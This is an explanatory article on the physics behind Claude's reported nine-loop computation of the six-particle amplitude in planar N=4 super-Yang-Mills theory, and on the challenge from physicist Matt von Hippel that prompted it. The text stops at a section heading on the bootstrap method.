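# Claude's nine-loop amplitude in N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory

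## What are scattering amplitudes, loops and N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory?

On 25 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, by Matt von Hippel, a theoretical physicist turned science writer. He reported that Claude, the company's AI model, had computed the six-particle scattering amplitude of planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory at nine loops. Physicists had set the previous record, eight loops, in 2023.

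### Amplitudes and probabilities

Physicists study the smallest pieces of matter largely by colliding them and recording what flies out. Quantum theory predicts only the odds of each possible outcome of a collision. A scattering amplitude is the formula physicists use to calculate those odds. They put in the energies and directions of the incoming and outgoing particles and get back a complex number, which can be pictured as an arrow. Squaring the arrow's length gives the probability.

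The direction matters because there are usually several routes from the same start to the same finish, and physicists must add the arrows for all the routes before squaring the length of the result. Suppose two routes each have an arrow of length 0.3. Each alone would give a probability of 9 percent. If the arrows point the same way, they add up to an arrow of length 0.6, which gives a probability of 36 percent, twice the sum of the separate probabilities. If they point in opposite directions, they cancel, and the outcome never happens.

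Collider physicists express this probability as a cross section, a measure of how often a process occurs. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva makes most of its Higgs bosons by fusing two gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. To a first approximation, squaring a single amplitude gives the cross section for this process, as the Stanford physicist Lance Dixon explains in his slides, *Another 8 Loop Form Factor in Planar N=4 SYM* (2025). Experimenters can compare the predicted rate with the number of Higgs bosons they count.

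The "six" in "six-particle" is the total number of particles that go in and come out, as von Hippel explained on the blog 4gravitons. For example, three particles can collide and produce three, or two can collide and produce four.

### Feynman diagrams and loops

Outside a few special cases, nobody knows how to calculate an amplitude exactly. Physicists approximate it in steps, usually with Feynman diagrams. Each diagram shows one way in which the incoming particles could turn into the outgoing ones, with lines for particles and points where lines meet for interactions. As Pagès (2026) describes in *AI for amplitudes*, physicists draw the diagrams, use the rules of the theory to turn each into a mathematical expression, carry out the integrals and add up the results.

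Every meeting point multiplies the diagram's contribution by the coupling, a number that measures how strongly the particles interact. If the coupling is small, diagrams with many meeting points contribute little, so physicists can start with the simplest diagrams and add the others as corrections.

The simplest ones look like trees, with branches that never rejoin. Now draw one more line inside such a tree. The new line has to begin and end somewhere, so it adds two meeting points and with them two factors of the coupling. It also closes a circuit. That circuit is a loop, and the number of loops in the diagrams is the order of the correction. Physicists write the whole amplitude as a series,

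A = A₀ + A₁x + A₂x² + A₃x³ + …

where x is proportional to the square of the coupling, A₀ comes from the trees, A₁ from the diagrams with one loop, and so on. Each of the A's is itself a formula that depends on the energies and directions of the particles. To compute the nine-loop amplitude is to find A₉.

As an invented example of how the terms shrink, let x be 0.1 and let the coefficients grow with each order (1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and so on), since the number of diagrams also grows.

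| Loops included | Newest term | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 1.125 |
| 4 | 0.0014 | 1.1264 |
| 9 | 0.000005 | 1.127014 |

The full sum is about 1.127017. Using the trees alone gives an error of 11 percent, and including terms up to two loops reduces it to well under 1 percent. This is why von Hippel, in *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (2026), on 4gravitons, describes the loop as "a rough measure of the precision of the end result".

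### Why each loop costs so much more

The terms get harder to calculate as they get smaller, for reasons that compound one another. One is the number of diagrams. A collision in which two gluons produce four already requires 220 diagrams without any loops, and each extra line can attach in many places.

Loops also require integrals. At each point where lines meet, the energy and momentum flowing in must equal what flows out. In a tree diagram, this fixes the momentum on every line, but in a loop, any amount of extra momentum can circulate without breaking the rule. Quantum theory requires physicists to add up the contributions from all possible amounts, which they do with an integral. Energy and momentum together have four components, so each loop adds four integrations, and a nine-loop diagram has thirty-six that depend on one another. The resulting functions also become more elaborate at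 each order.

Physicists can greatly reduce the work by combining diagrams, but it still grows with each loop. For the full four-particle amplitude of N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory, they needed nine distinct integrals at three loops and fifty at four. Von Hippel's rule of thumb on 4gravitons is that the difficulty typically rises exponentially with the number of loops, or even factorially. Between three loops and nine, work that doubles with each loop increases 64-fold, while work that grows factorially (by a factor of four at the fourth loop, five at the fifth and so on) increases about 60,000-fold.

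For real particles, there is also less and less to gain from adding more loops. Most practical problems need one, two or three, according to Antipov (2026), in *Claude самостоятельно решил задачу квантовой физики за прежним пределом человеческих расчётов*, a news report on Claude's result. Once the next term in the series is much smaller than the error bar on a measurement, computing it won't sharpen the comparison with theory. Collider predictions have other sources of uncertainty, such as imperfect knowledge of how quarks and gluons share a proton's momentum.

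Even three loops can be too difficult to calculate. According to Dixon, two loops was the state of the art until 2025 for the collision of two gluons that produces a Higgs boson and another gluon. This count leaves out the loop of heavy top quarks that connects the gluons to the Higgs, since they don't interact directly. Physicists shrink that loop to a single point to make the calculation manageable. By May 2026 Pagès could list a three-loop result, though only in an approximation that treats the number of "colors" as large.

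### Gluons and the strong force

Color is the charge that the strong force acts on, much as electromagnetism acts on electric charge. Color charge comes in three kinds and is unrelated to visible color. Quarks carry it, and gluons pass the strong force between them, which holds protons and neutrons together. Quantum chromodynamics, or QCD, is the theory of the strong force.

QCD is harder than the theory of electricity and light mainly because gluons carry color themselves, so they attract, repel, split and merge. Particles of light have no electric charge and pass through one another almost undisturbed. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills published the mathematics for force carriers that interact with one another in 1954, and physicists call any theory built on it a Yang-Mills theory. QCD is a Yang-Mills theory with quarks added.

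There are many others, most of which describe nothing in nature. Biologists use the word "theory" for an explanation that has survived a great deal of testing, but theoretical physicists use it for something closer to a specification: a list of quantum fields, their properties and the ways they interact. Von Hippel wrote in *A Theorist's Theory*, on 4gravitons, that the fields need not exist so long as the mathematics is more or less consistent.

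### Supersymmetry, and why there are four of them

N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory is a specification of this kind. "Super" is short for supersymmetry, a proposed relation between particles with different spin. Spin is a fixed amount of rotation that each type of particle has. It is 1 for a gluon, ½ for a quark or an electron, and 0 for the Higgs boson. A supersymmetric theory stays the same when particles are exchanged for partners whose spin differs by ½, just as a square stays the same after a quarter turn.

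The N counts the independent supersymmetric "turns" a theory allows. These are like the ways a shape can rotate, which are more numerous for a solid shape than for a flat one. Von Hippel worked through the consequences in *N=4* (2012), on 4gravitons. With N=1, a gluon has one turn, which leads to one partner of spin ½. With N=2, it has two turns and two such partners, and making both turns in succession leads to a particle of spin 0. With N=4, it has four partners of spin ½, and six of spin 0 because there are six ways to pick two turns out of four. Making a third turn leads back up to spin ½, and making all four leads to a gluon spinning the opposite way.

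A theory of gluons can have at most four supersymmetries. Applied in turn, the four change a gluon spinning one way into a gluon spinning the other way. A fifth would require a particle of higher spin, which brings in gravity.

N=4 super-Yang-Mills has so much symmetry that the number of colors and the value of one coupling determine all its interactions, according to *Solving Scattering in N = 4 Super-Yang-Mills Theory* (2022), by Arkani-Hamed, Dixon and colleagues. Every particle in the theory is massless, and the coupling is the same at all energies. In QCD, each type of quark has its own mass, and the coupling changes with energy. It is small in high-energy collisions but so large inside a proton that the series in loops is useless there.

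### The planar limit

Claude's problem is set in a further simplification of the full theory, in which the number of colors grows without limit while the coupling shrinks so that its square times the number of colors stays constant. Most of the diagrams then no longer contribute.

They do so because of how colors add up. Each diagram includes a sum over all the colors its internal lines could carry. A diagram that can be drawn flat on paper, with no lines crossing, leaves more of those colors free to vary than a diagram with the same number of meeting points whose lines have to cross. The more colors there are, the more the flat diagrams outweigh the rest, and in the limit of infinitely many colors only the flat ones contribute. "Planar" means that physicists keep the flat diagrams and discard the others.

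For QCD, which has three colors, this is an adequate approximation because the discarded diagrams typically contribute about one part in nine, where nine is the square of the number of colors. The three-loop Higgs result relies on the same idea.

In N=4 super-Yang-Mills, the planar limit leaves fewer diagrams and exposes an additional symmetry, which reduces the number of variables in an amplitude by five. A six-particle amplitude would ordinarily depend on eight variables. In the planar theory, it depends on three once physicists have divided out a part they already know to all orders.

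### A theory that does not describe our world

N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory does not describe anything in nature, so nobody will test the nine-loop amplitude at a collider. No experiment has found a supersymmetric partner of any known particle, let alone the full set that N=4 requires. The theory has no ordinary quarks and no protons, and its planar version has infinitely many colors, while QCD has three.

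Physicists study the theory because they can get much further with it. Arkani-Hamed and colleagues call it the "hydrogen atom" of particle scattering. Hydrogen was the one atom whose equations physicists could solve exactly in the early days of quantum mechanics, and what they learned from it helped them with all the others. Many physicists believe that the planar theory also has an exact solution, not yet found, that would replace the endless series of loops with a single description valid at any coupling. High-loop results provide clues to this solution and let physicists try out methods. Physicists now use some of the techniques they developed on N=4 super-Yang-Mills to make precise predictions for colliders.

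Pagès calls N=4 super-Yang-Mills "a close cousin of QCD" and compares the production of a Higgs boson and a gluon in QCD with its nearest equivalent in the planar N=4 theory. Through three loops, the most intricate part of the QCD formula is identical to the N=4 one. The remaining parts are simpler in structure but still have to be calculated in QCD, so a result in one theory can't replace a result in the other. Physicists had calculated the QCD quantity to three loops and its N=4 equivalent to eight.

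### Language-model agents

Claude is a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. As a chatbot it only writes replies, but as an agent it can also use a computer. A person states a goal, the model writes code, and the computer runs the code and adds the output, including any error messages, to the model's text. The model then writes more code, and the cycle repeats for hours or days. If a program crashes because it ran out of memory, the model can use the error message to write a version that uses less memory. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people supply the goal and no longer need to supply the method, although Claude remains much weaker at judging which goals are worth choosing. For the nine-loop calculation, the model worked inside Claude Science, Anthropic's system for researchers, and the goal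 was to calculate the amplitude.

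## Why did a physicist challenge AI companies to compute nine loops?

The goal came from a post on the blog 4gravitons on 7 August 2026, seven weeks before Anthropic's announcement. In it, von Hippel listed some unsolved problems in his former field. He wrote that he would really start to worry about AI once it could solve problems like these, and he dared AI companies to solve one with the computing power an ordinary academic has.

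### Von Hippel's background

Von Hippel had worked on this amplitude before he became a science writer, so he knew from experience how much labor each loop takes. He co-authored the 2016 paper that took it to five loops and the 2019 work that took it to six and seven, according to 新智元's *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题* (2026), a Chinese news report on Claude's result.

Von Hippel had no comparable expertise in AI. In the Anthropic post, he recalls hearing from well-informed people who were confident that superintelligence was a few years away, and from others who were just as confident that language models were near their ceiling and would never do impressive work in physics. He had put off forming an opinion until he could watch a language model make progress on something he knew was hard because he had tried something similar himself.

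### The argument of the August post

The post's title, *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field*, is von Hippel's joke about scholars, himself included, who doubt AI until it reaches their own subject. His first example was board games. After the computer Deep Blue won at chess in 1997, Go players could answer that their game was too complex for a machine. A typical Go position has around 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, so a program cannot look far ahead by checking every sequence of moves. AlphaGo still won at Go in 2016 because it had learned which moves were worth considering.

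AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, came next. It learned from a large archive of experimentally measured structures, and scientists in other fields could reply that they had no such archive. Language models then began to search the scientific literature and imitate the reasoning in mathematical proofs. By August, as von Hippel described it, the doubters were suggesting instead that AI might find counterexamples but not new concepts, or that it might do well in mathematics, with its clear rules, but badly in physics.

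A list like this is weaker evidence than it seems, because it includes only fields where the doubters were wrong and leaves out those where AI has made no progress. Von Hippel wrote that scattering amplitudes were special. He knew that everyone on the list had thought the same of their own subject, but he did not claim that his field had to be next: "I'm aware of this pattern. But I'm willing to take the risk."

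### What he asked for

He named two problems. One was to determine whether a theory called N=8 supergravity produces infinities at seven loops. The other was to find the six-particle amplitude of N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory at nine loops. He added that going one loop beyond the state of the art in gravitational-wave or collider physics would also count.

Those last two options have practical uses. Amplitudes specialists calculate how two black holes deflect each other, and each further loop makes the predicted signal at gravitational-wave detectors more precise. The physicist Thomas Gehrmann told the field's summer conference that predicting Large Hadron Collider results to within 1 percent will probably require three loops, according to *Amplitudes 2026*, von Hippel's July report on the meeting.

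AI was already making small contributions to the field. At the same conference, Zihan Zhou presented a general formula for a geometric object related to water waves. He and Nima Arkani-Hamed had found the formula with Claude's help. In his August post, von Hippel ruled out the "student-level results" that AI had produced so far. He wanted AI to solve a big outstanding problem using "the kinds of computer resources an academic has access to".

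He set no deadline or prize, and he gave no figure for the computing power allowed. Academics may have anything from a desktop machine to a share of a national supercomputer, so the condition excludes a company's data center but not much else. He also did not say how much people could help, or whether the computing power used to run the AI model should count along with that used for the physics calculation.

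Von Hippel later acknowledged on 4gravitons that the idea of using nine loops as a test came out of conversations in June at Lancefest, a conference in Edinburgh in honor of Lance Dixon. He credited in particular a talk by the physicist Anastasia Volovich, who had called the nine-loop calculation a benchmark "against which any 'AI takeover' should be measured". A month before the conference, Pagès had listed "Solving loop 9" among the aims of a project that includes Dixon and trains its own AI models on amplitudes.

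### Infinities in a quantum theory of gravity

The supergravity problem is whether a quantum theory of gravity can give finite answers. The momentum circulating in a loop has no upper limit, so a loop integral is finite only if the contributions shrink fast enough as the momentum grows. Similarly, the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … stays below 1.65 however many terms one adds, while 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … eventually passes any number. Physicists say that a loop integral diverges when it behaves like the second sum.

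Divergences also appear in the theories of electromagnetism and the strong force, where physicists handle them with a procedure called renormalization. The divergences in these theories take only a few forms, and physicists can absorb each one into a constant they have to measure anyway, such as the mass of a particle or the strength of the coupling. Once they have measured those few constants, they can predict everything else.

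Renormalization fails for gravity because gravity acts on energy. The more energy the circulating particles carry, the more strongly they interact, so the contributions from high momentum shrink too slowly, and each extra loop makes this worse. New forms of infinity appear as loops are added, and each needs another constant from experiment. At everyday energies the terms containing these constants are far too small to matter, so physicists can use Einstein's theory as a quantum theory. At extremely high energies all of the terms matter, and the theory would need infinitely many measurements before it could predict anything. Marc Goroff and Augusto Sagnotti found in 1985 that Einstein's theory has an infinity of this kind at two loops, even without matter.

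Supersymmetry may solve this problem. The graviton, the hypothetical particle that carries gravity, has spin 2, while the gluon has spin 1, so a theory of gravity can have up to eight supersymmetries, twice as many as a theory of gluons. N=8 supergravity is the theory with all eight. Besides the graviton, it contains 8 particles of spin 3/2, 28 of spin 1, 56 of spin ½ and 70 of spin 0. Their contributions to the loop integrals largely cancel.

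Physicists don't yet know how far the cancellation goes. Many once expected an infinity at three loops. Zvi Bern and several groups of collaborators did the calculations and found none at three loops, four or, in 2018, five. The theory's known symmetries also rule out an infinity at six loops, but not at seven.

The 2018 calculation gave some reason to expect an infinity in ordinary four-dimensional spacetime. Physicists can treat the number of spacetime dimensions as adjustable and raise it until an infinity appears. At five loops, one appeared at 4.8 dimensions, the lowest number at which the known symmetries allow it. The same type of infinity would appear in four dimensions at seven loops, unless something that nobody has identified cancels it.

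An infinity at seven loops would mean that N=8 supergravity needs at least one extra constant from experiment, and probably more at higher loops. Like Einstein's theory, it would then be a good low-energy approximation to some deeper theory, such as string theory. A finite result would be more surprising. Physicists would have to look for a hidden reason why the infinities cancel, and the eighth loop could still diverge. Even if the theory were finite at every loop, it would not describe our world, because its particles don't match the ones physicists have found.

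### Why a problem in computation

Von Hippel avoided problems that require a new idea. He called ideas "mysterious things" because nobody can say how hard one is to find until somebody has found it. If an AI proves a conjecture that stood for fifty years, outsiders have trouble judging the size of the achievement. The conjecture may be deep, or few people with the right training may have tried it. The difficulty of a computation seemed to him easier to judge, because physicists can see how much more work each loop takes than the last and estimate how much another would take.

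He was also thinking about the danger from AI. Stories in which AI destroys civilization often involve tiny self-replicating robots designed on a computer, or manipulation so precise that the AI must first simulate its victims' minds. Critics have replied that no one could build enough computers for either. An AI could do either only if it found a way around the need for computing power. This is why, on 4gravitons, he asked the companies to show that "a computational limit everyone expected to be a problem doesn't actually matter".

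The limit on computing power is essential to that argument. Von Hippel wrote that researchers could in principle solve any of his problems with known methods and enough computers, so a company that reached nine loops that way would have shown only that it had enough computers. The limit excludes efforts as expensive as the one OpenAI announced the following month, when it said its AI had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Von Hippel put the cost at $15 million in *It Got to My Field* (2026), his follow-up on 4gravitons. Few theoretical physicists could spend that much on one problem.

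But computation and ideas are less separate than he suggested. An estimate of how much computing a calculation needs is based on known methods, and nobody had proved that the nine-loop amplitude requires some minimum number of steps. A better way of organizing the work might reduce the computing needed, but finding one takes an idea, which is as hard to predict as any other.

People did much of the work on nine loops. He Song, a physicist at the Institute of Theoretical Physics in Beijing, and two students were working on the same amplitude. They used its symmetries at every stage of the calculation, rather than only at the end as a filter or a check. This split the problem into smaller parts and cut the memory it needed. 韩 (2026) reports in *我国科学家借助新方法与AI，突破最大超对称杨–米尔斯理论高圈计算难关* that a single workstation could then hold the huge set of candidate answers for a high-loop calculation. After long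 preparation, and with AI helping on the tedious steps, their nine-loop run took no more than half a day. It produced the core of the answer but not yet the complete function.

A shortage of computers was not in itself the obstacle at nine loops. Von Hippel had expected that anyone without a great deal of computing power would need a new technique, but he conceded in his follow-up that Claude had not needed one. The method had already been published across several papers, some of them his own.

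This changes what a success can show. An AI that settles a question with a new idea has found something people missed, even if nobody can tell how well hidden it was, whereas one that completes a long calculation efficiently has shown that it can carry out an intricate procedure without wasting resources. That is useful to physicists, but it is weak evidence that AI can get around the limits on simulating molecules or minds, because the planar theory has exceptional symmetry and there is no reason to expect as much in a human brain. AlphaFold, which is on von Hippel's own list, supports his worry better because it predicts a protein's final shape without the enormous computing power needed to simulate the folding atom by atom.

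### From the challenge to the announcement

Some Anthropic staff read the August post and decided to try one of its problems, so von Hippel called the post "a bit of a self-fulfilling prophecy". Before the end of August, two physicists at the company wrote to tell him they had met his challenge. Most of the dates below come from 新智元.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 May | Pagès presents "Solving loop 9" as a goal for AI at a workshop in Michigan |
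| 24–26 June | Volovich proposes nine loops as a benchmark for AI at Lancefest |
| 7 August | Von Hippel publishes his challenge |
| End of August | Two Anthropic physicists tell von Hippel that Claude has computed the amplitude |
| 1 September | Anthropic's team contacts Dixon, and the company releases Claude Fable 5.1, the model it used |
| 17 September | He Song's group posts the core of its own nine-loop answer online |
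| 25 September | Anthropic publishes von Hippel's guest post, for which it paid him |

Claude's answer therefore arrived within about three and a half weeks of the challenge. If the dates are right, Anthropic's physicists ran the calculation shortly before the public could use the same model. A few days after their message, He Song's group told von Hippel that it had also reached nine loops.

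## What kind of formula is the six-particle amplitude?

The nine-loop problem involves six particles because physicists already have a formula for four or five particles that works at every loop order. *Eight loop form factors, amplitudes and patterns in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory* (Dixon and Li, 2026) calls the scattering of six gluons, in its easiest arrangement of spins, the "simplest nontrivial amplitude" of the planar theory.

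### The formula for four and five particles

In 2005 Zvi Bern, Lance Dixon and Vladimir Smirnov calculated the four-particle amplitude at three loops. After doing the integrals, they found that the result repeated a structure already present at lower loops, as the physicist Trnka recounts in conference slides. They conjectured that the pattern never stops. Their conjecture, the BDS formula, builds the whole series out of the one-loop term. Leaving aside some details about infinities, it is

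A = A₀ × exp(γM₁ + constants)

where A₀ is the tree amplitude and M₁ is the one-loop correction divided by A₀. The multiplier γ is a series of plain numbers that physicists can calculate to any order:

γ = g² − 3.29g⁴ + 23.8g⁶ − …

Here g² is the square of the coupling times the number of colors, divided by 16π², and each loop adds one factor of g². The exponential of X is 1 + X + X²/2 + X³/6 + …, so the two-loop term is half the square of M₁, minus 3.29 times M₁, plus a constant. Its dependence on the momenta therefore follows from M₁, without calculating any two-loop diagrams.

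### Three cross ratios

Physicists later explained the formula's success by the additional symmetry of the planar theory. In the planar limit, the particles have a fixed order around the edge of the diagram. Their momenta can be drawn as arrows, head to tail in that order, with the arrows of the incoming particles reversed. Because momentum is conserved, the arrows form a closed polygon with one side for each particle.

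The symmetry can shift, rotate or rescale this polygon, or invert it by moving each corner from a distance r from some center to a distance 1/r. If there were no infinities, the amplitude divided by its tree value would stay the same under these changes. The infinities break the symmetry in a way that physicists can calculate exactly, and the BDS formula accounts for this. The rest of the amplitude can depend only on combinations of distances that the symmetry leaves unchanged.

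Let d₁₃ be the squared distance between corners 1 and 3, defined as in relativity by energy squared minus momentum squared. The squared distance between neighboring corners is zero because the side between them is the momentum of a massless particle. Turning the polygon inside out divides d₁₃ by the squares of r₁ and r₃, the distances of the two corners from the center. These factors cancel only in a fraction where each corner appears equally often in the numerator and the denominator.

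With four corners, the only nonzero distances are d₁₃ and d₂₄. They have no corner in common, so nothing can cancel. With five, one can try putting d₁₃ on top. Corner 3 then requires d₃₅ below, corner 5 requires d₅₂ on top, corner 2 requires d₂₄ below, and corner 4 requires d₄₁ on top. Corner 1 now appears twice on top and never below, so the attempt fails. Six corners have nine nonzero distances and only six corners to balance, which leaves three independent fractions:

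u = d₁₃d₄₆ / (d₁₄d₃₆)

v = d₂₄d₅₁ / (d₂₅d₄₁)

w = d₃₅d₆₂ / (d₃₆d₅₂)

These are the cross ratios. Collider physicists use the same distances under another name. If particles 1 and 2 are both outgoing, d₁₃ is the square of their total energy, measured by an observer for whom their momenta cancel, and d₁₄ is the same quantity for particles 1, 2 and 3. Doubling every energy in the collision multiplies each distance by four and leaves u, v and w unchanged.

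Since four or five particles have no cross ratios, the BDS formula could leave out only constants. For six particles, the symmetry allows an extra function of u, v and w, but doesn't require one. In 2008 a group that included Bern, Dixon and Anastasia Volovich calculated the six-particle amplitude at two loops and found that it contains the extra function.

### Dividing out the infinite part

A massless gluon can emit and reabsorb other gluons that have almost no energy or that travel exactly alongside it, and the contributions of these gluons add up to infinity. These infinities differ from the ones in quantum gravity that come from very high momentum, which N=4 super-Yang-Mills does not have. Physicists make the integrals finite by working in a number of dimensions slightly different from four, then study how the answer grows as that number approaches four.

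The six-particle amplitude and the BDS formula grow in the same way. Suppose that the logarithm of the amplitude is 0.7 plus a growing term, and that the logarithm of the BDS formula is 0.5 plus the same growing term. To divide one by the other, physicists subtract the logarithms, and 0.2 is left. Caron-Huot, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Six-Gluon Amplitudes in Planar N=4 Super-Yang-Mills Theory*, the paper von Hippel co-wrote, split the amplitude into three factors:

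A = A(BDS) × exp(R) × P

The remainder function R and the ratio function P are both finite. P equals 1 for the simplest arrangement of spins. R begins at two loops, because the BDS formula already contains everything at one loop.

For calculations at high loop orders, physicists put a finite piece of the one-loop term back in. Dixon and Liu (2023), in *An Eight Loop Amplitude via Antipodal Duality*, the paper that set the previous record, used

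E = (1/ρ) × exp(γE₁ + R)

where E₁ is a one-loop function of the cross ratios and ρ is a series of plain numbers. No information is lost, since anyone who knows E can recover R. Physicists prefer E because it satisfies stricter mathematical conditions, which make it easier to find. In this convention, the nine-loop amplitude is the coefficient of g¹⁸ in E.

### MHV and NMHV

A gluon can spin in either of two ways around its direction of motion, like a right-handed or a left-handed screw. Physicists call this its helicity, and each combination of helicities has its own amplitude. To compare these amplitudes, physicists treat all six gluons as outgoing and reverse the helicity of any incoming gluon.

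In a supersymmetric theory, the amplitude is zero if all the gluons, or all but one, have the same helicity. For six gluons, the first nonzero amplitude has two gluons of one helicity and four of the other, and is called maximally helicity-violating, or MHV. The amplitude with three of each is called next-to-MHV, or NMHV. The amplitude with four and two is the mirror image of the MHV one and adds nothing new. Supersymmetry determines the amplitudes for the theory's other particles from these, so the six-particle problem requires only the MHV and NMHV amplitudes. With four or five gluons, the only nonzero amplitudes are MHV and their mirror images.

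The MHV amplitude has one unknown function of u, v and w at each loop order. The NMHV amplitude has two, and each appears with the cross ratios in three different orders, multiplied by algebraic factors. In 2019 Caron-Huot and colleagues reached seven loops for MHV and six for NMHV.

The "six-particle amplitude" in the announcement of Claude's nine-loop result is almost certainly the MHV amplitude, the simpler of two functions. According to 新智元, one of Claude's two calculations used antipodal duality, an unexplained relation between the six-particle amplitude and a simpler quantity. Dixon and Liu state that relation only for MHV. The data that He Song's group posted are also for MHV. *Antipodal Self-Duality for Generalized Fishnets from Integrability* (2026) cites them as *The symbols of six-gluon MHV amplitudes through nine loops*.

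### From logarithms to polylogarithms

The functions in these formulas are relatives of the logarithm. The natural logarithm of x is the area under the curve 1/t between t = 1 and t = x, so it takes one integration to make. One can also build −log(1 − z) by integrating 1/(1 − t) from 0 to z, which gives the series

z + z²/2 + z³/3 + z⁴/4 + …

Now divide this function by its variable and integrate again. Each term picks up another division by its own power, and the result is the dilogarithm,

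Li₂(z) = z + z²/4 + z³/9 + z⁴/16 + …

Another round gives Li₃(z), which has cubes in the denominators, and so on. At z = 1 the dilogarithm is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which equals π²/6, just under 1.65.

Physicists need a larger family of functions, called generalized polylogarithms, in which each integration may divide by t − a for a different number a, instead of always by t. The weight of such a function is the number of integrations, so a logarithm has weight 1 and a dilogarithm has weight 2. Weights add when functions are multiplied, so log x log y also has weight 2. Constants have weights too, and π² has weight 2 because the dilogarithm of 1 is π²/6.

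At L loops, every term in the six-particle amplitude has weight 2L, as far as anyone has calculated. In QCD, a two-loop formula typically contains functions of weight 4 along with others of every lower weight. In Higgs production, the highest-weight part of the QCD formula matches the N=4 formula. The six-particle amplitude is unusually simple even within the N=4 theory, where some amplitudes with more particles contain integrals that polylogarithms cannot express.

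At one loop the weight is 2, and the function E₁ fits on a line:

E₁ = Li₂(1 − 1/u) + Li₂(1 − 1/v) + Li₂(1 − 1/w)

If all three cross ratios equal 1, each term is Li₂(0), and the function is zero. If all three equal ½, each term is Li₂(−1), which is −π²/12, and the total is about −2.47. This function and the BDS formula together give the complete one-loop answer.

At nine loops the weight is 18, and writing the answer out in polylogarithms would be impractical. Dixon and Liu note that the number of polylogarithms needed grows about fivefold with each step in weight, so the seven-loop amplitude might take around a billion terms. The nine-loop amplitude is four steps higher in weight, so at the same rate it would take several hundred billion.

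### The symbol

Long polylogarithmic formulas are also hard to compare, because the same function can be written in forms that look unrelated. For example, Li₂(z) + Li₂(1 − z) equals π²/6 − log z log(1 − z). Physicists therefore translate each function into a code called the symbol, which makes such relations easy to see.

Physicists find the symbol by undoing the integrations one at a time. The derivative of a polylogarithm is a sum of terms, each a polylogarithm whose weight is lower by one times the derivative of a logarithm. For each term, they write the logarithm's argument as the last letter of a word, then differentiate the lower-weight polylogarithm to find the letter before it. When the number of steps equals the original weight, only words and their coefficients are left. The sign ⊗ separates the letters, whose order matters.

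Take log x log y. By the product rule, its derivative has two parts. In one, the derivative falls on log y, so the last letter is y and the remaining function is log x. In the other, the roles are swapped. The symbol is therefore

x⊗y + y⊗x

For the dilogarithm, the last integration was over −log(1 − t) divided by t. Undoing it gives the last letter z and leaves −log(1 − z), so the symbol of Li₂(z) is

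−(1 − z)⊗z

Replacing z with 1 − z shows that Li₂(1 − z) has the symbol −z⊗(1 − z). Adding this to the symbol of Li₂(z) gives exactly minus the symbol of log z log(1 − z). This is the relation above without the π²/6. A constant has zero derivative, so it does not appear in the symbol, and physicists have to restore the constants separately. He Song's group posted the symbol, which is the core of the function but does not include these constants.

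Words also split up as logarithms do. Since log(xy) = log x + log y, a product inside a word becomes a sum of two words, and a quotient becomes a difference. Applied to the first term of the one-loop function, these rules turn Li₂(1 − 1/u) into

u⊗(1 − u) − u⊗u

With the matching pairs for v and w, the whole one-loop symbol has six words of two letters each.

### Nine letters

Two loops and beyond require three more letters besides the six that occur at one loop. Those six are the cross ratios u, v and w themselves and the differences 1 − u, 1 − v and 1 − w. The other three, called y_u, y_v and y_w, are more complicated. Physicists first define

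Δ = (1 − u − v − w)² − 4uvw

and the two numbers z₊ and z₋, which are half of u + v + w − 1 ± √Δ. Then y_u is (u − z₊)/(u − z₋), and y_v and y_w follow the same pattern. Reflecting the collision in a mirror leaves u, v and w alone but turns each y into 1/y.

If Δ is zero, z₊ and z₋ coincide and all three y's equal 1. This happens, for example, when u, v and w are all ¼. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so every word that contains a y drops out. The points where Δ is zero form a curved surface in the three-dimensional space of cross ratios, and on this surface the amplitude can be written with only six letters.

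Physicists can replace the letters with products and quotients of one another. Dixon and Liu mostly used u/(vw) in place of u, and (1 − u)/u in place of 1 − u, because some of the conditions on the amplitude then simply forbid certain pairs of neighboring letters. The choice changes the number of words in the symbol but not the function itself. Nobody has proved that nine letters are enough at every loop order, though no calculation so far has needed a tenth.

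### The size of the nine-loop formula

A word at nine loops has eighteen letters. With nine choices for each letter, there are 9¹⁸ possible words, about 1.5 × 10¹⁷, and each could in principle have its own coefficient. A computer checking a billion words per second would take almost five years to check them all. To begin the calculation, physicists must know in advance, from general conditions on the amplitude, that nearly all of the coefficients are zero.

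新智元 reports that the nine-loop symbol has more than 30 billion terms on the surface where Δ is zero. Dixon and Liu give the exact eight-loop count there as 1,671,656,292. On this surface, the amplitude's symbol has as many terms as the symbol of the simpler quantity related to it by antipodal duality, and Dixon and Li print that quantity's one- and two-loop symbols in full. These sources give the following counts for the surface alone.

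| Loops | Letters per word | Possible words with six letters | Words in the symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 36 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,296 | 12 |
| 8 | 16 | 2.8 trillion | 1.67 billion |
| 9 | 18 | 102 trillion | more than 30 billion |

At nine loops, about 3 in every 10,000 possible words occur. Reading these at one per second would take about 950 years. The symbol is even longer away from the surface, because it also includes words that contain a y.

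Few calculations need the symbol in this expanded form, so physicists store the amplitude as nested derivatives instead. They describe each function by up to nine simpler functions, one for each letter that can come last, and describe those in the same way. The same simpler functions recur, so a computer needs to store each one only once. Physicists also record the value of every function at u = v = w = 1 to recover the constants that the symbol omits.

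This saves a lot of space. At weight 11 there are about 31 billion possible words, but Dixon and Liu needed only 1,885 independent combinations of them, plus 251 functions that involve constants. They described the eight-loop amplitude, which has weight 16, by undoing five integrations and writing each of the 424 independent results in terms of these weight-11 functions. The file that defines the functions up to that weight is 80 megabytes and is available from *Cosmically Normalized Six-Point Amplitudes*, a data page at SLAC, the laboratory where Dixon works. A similar saving made it possible to compare Claude's two nine-loop calculations on 107,053 coefficients instead of tens of billions of words.

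## How does the bootstrap method find an amplitude without Feynman diagrams?

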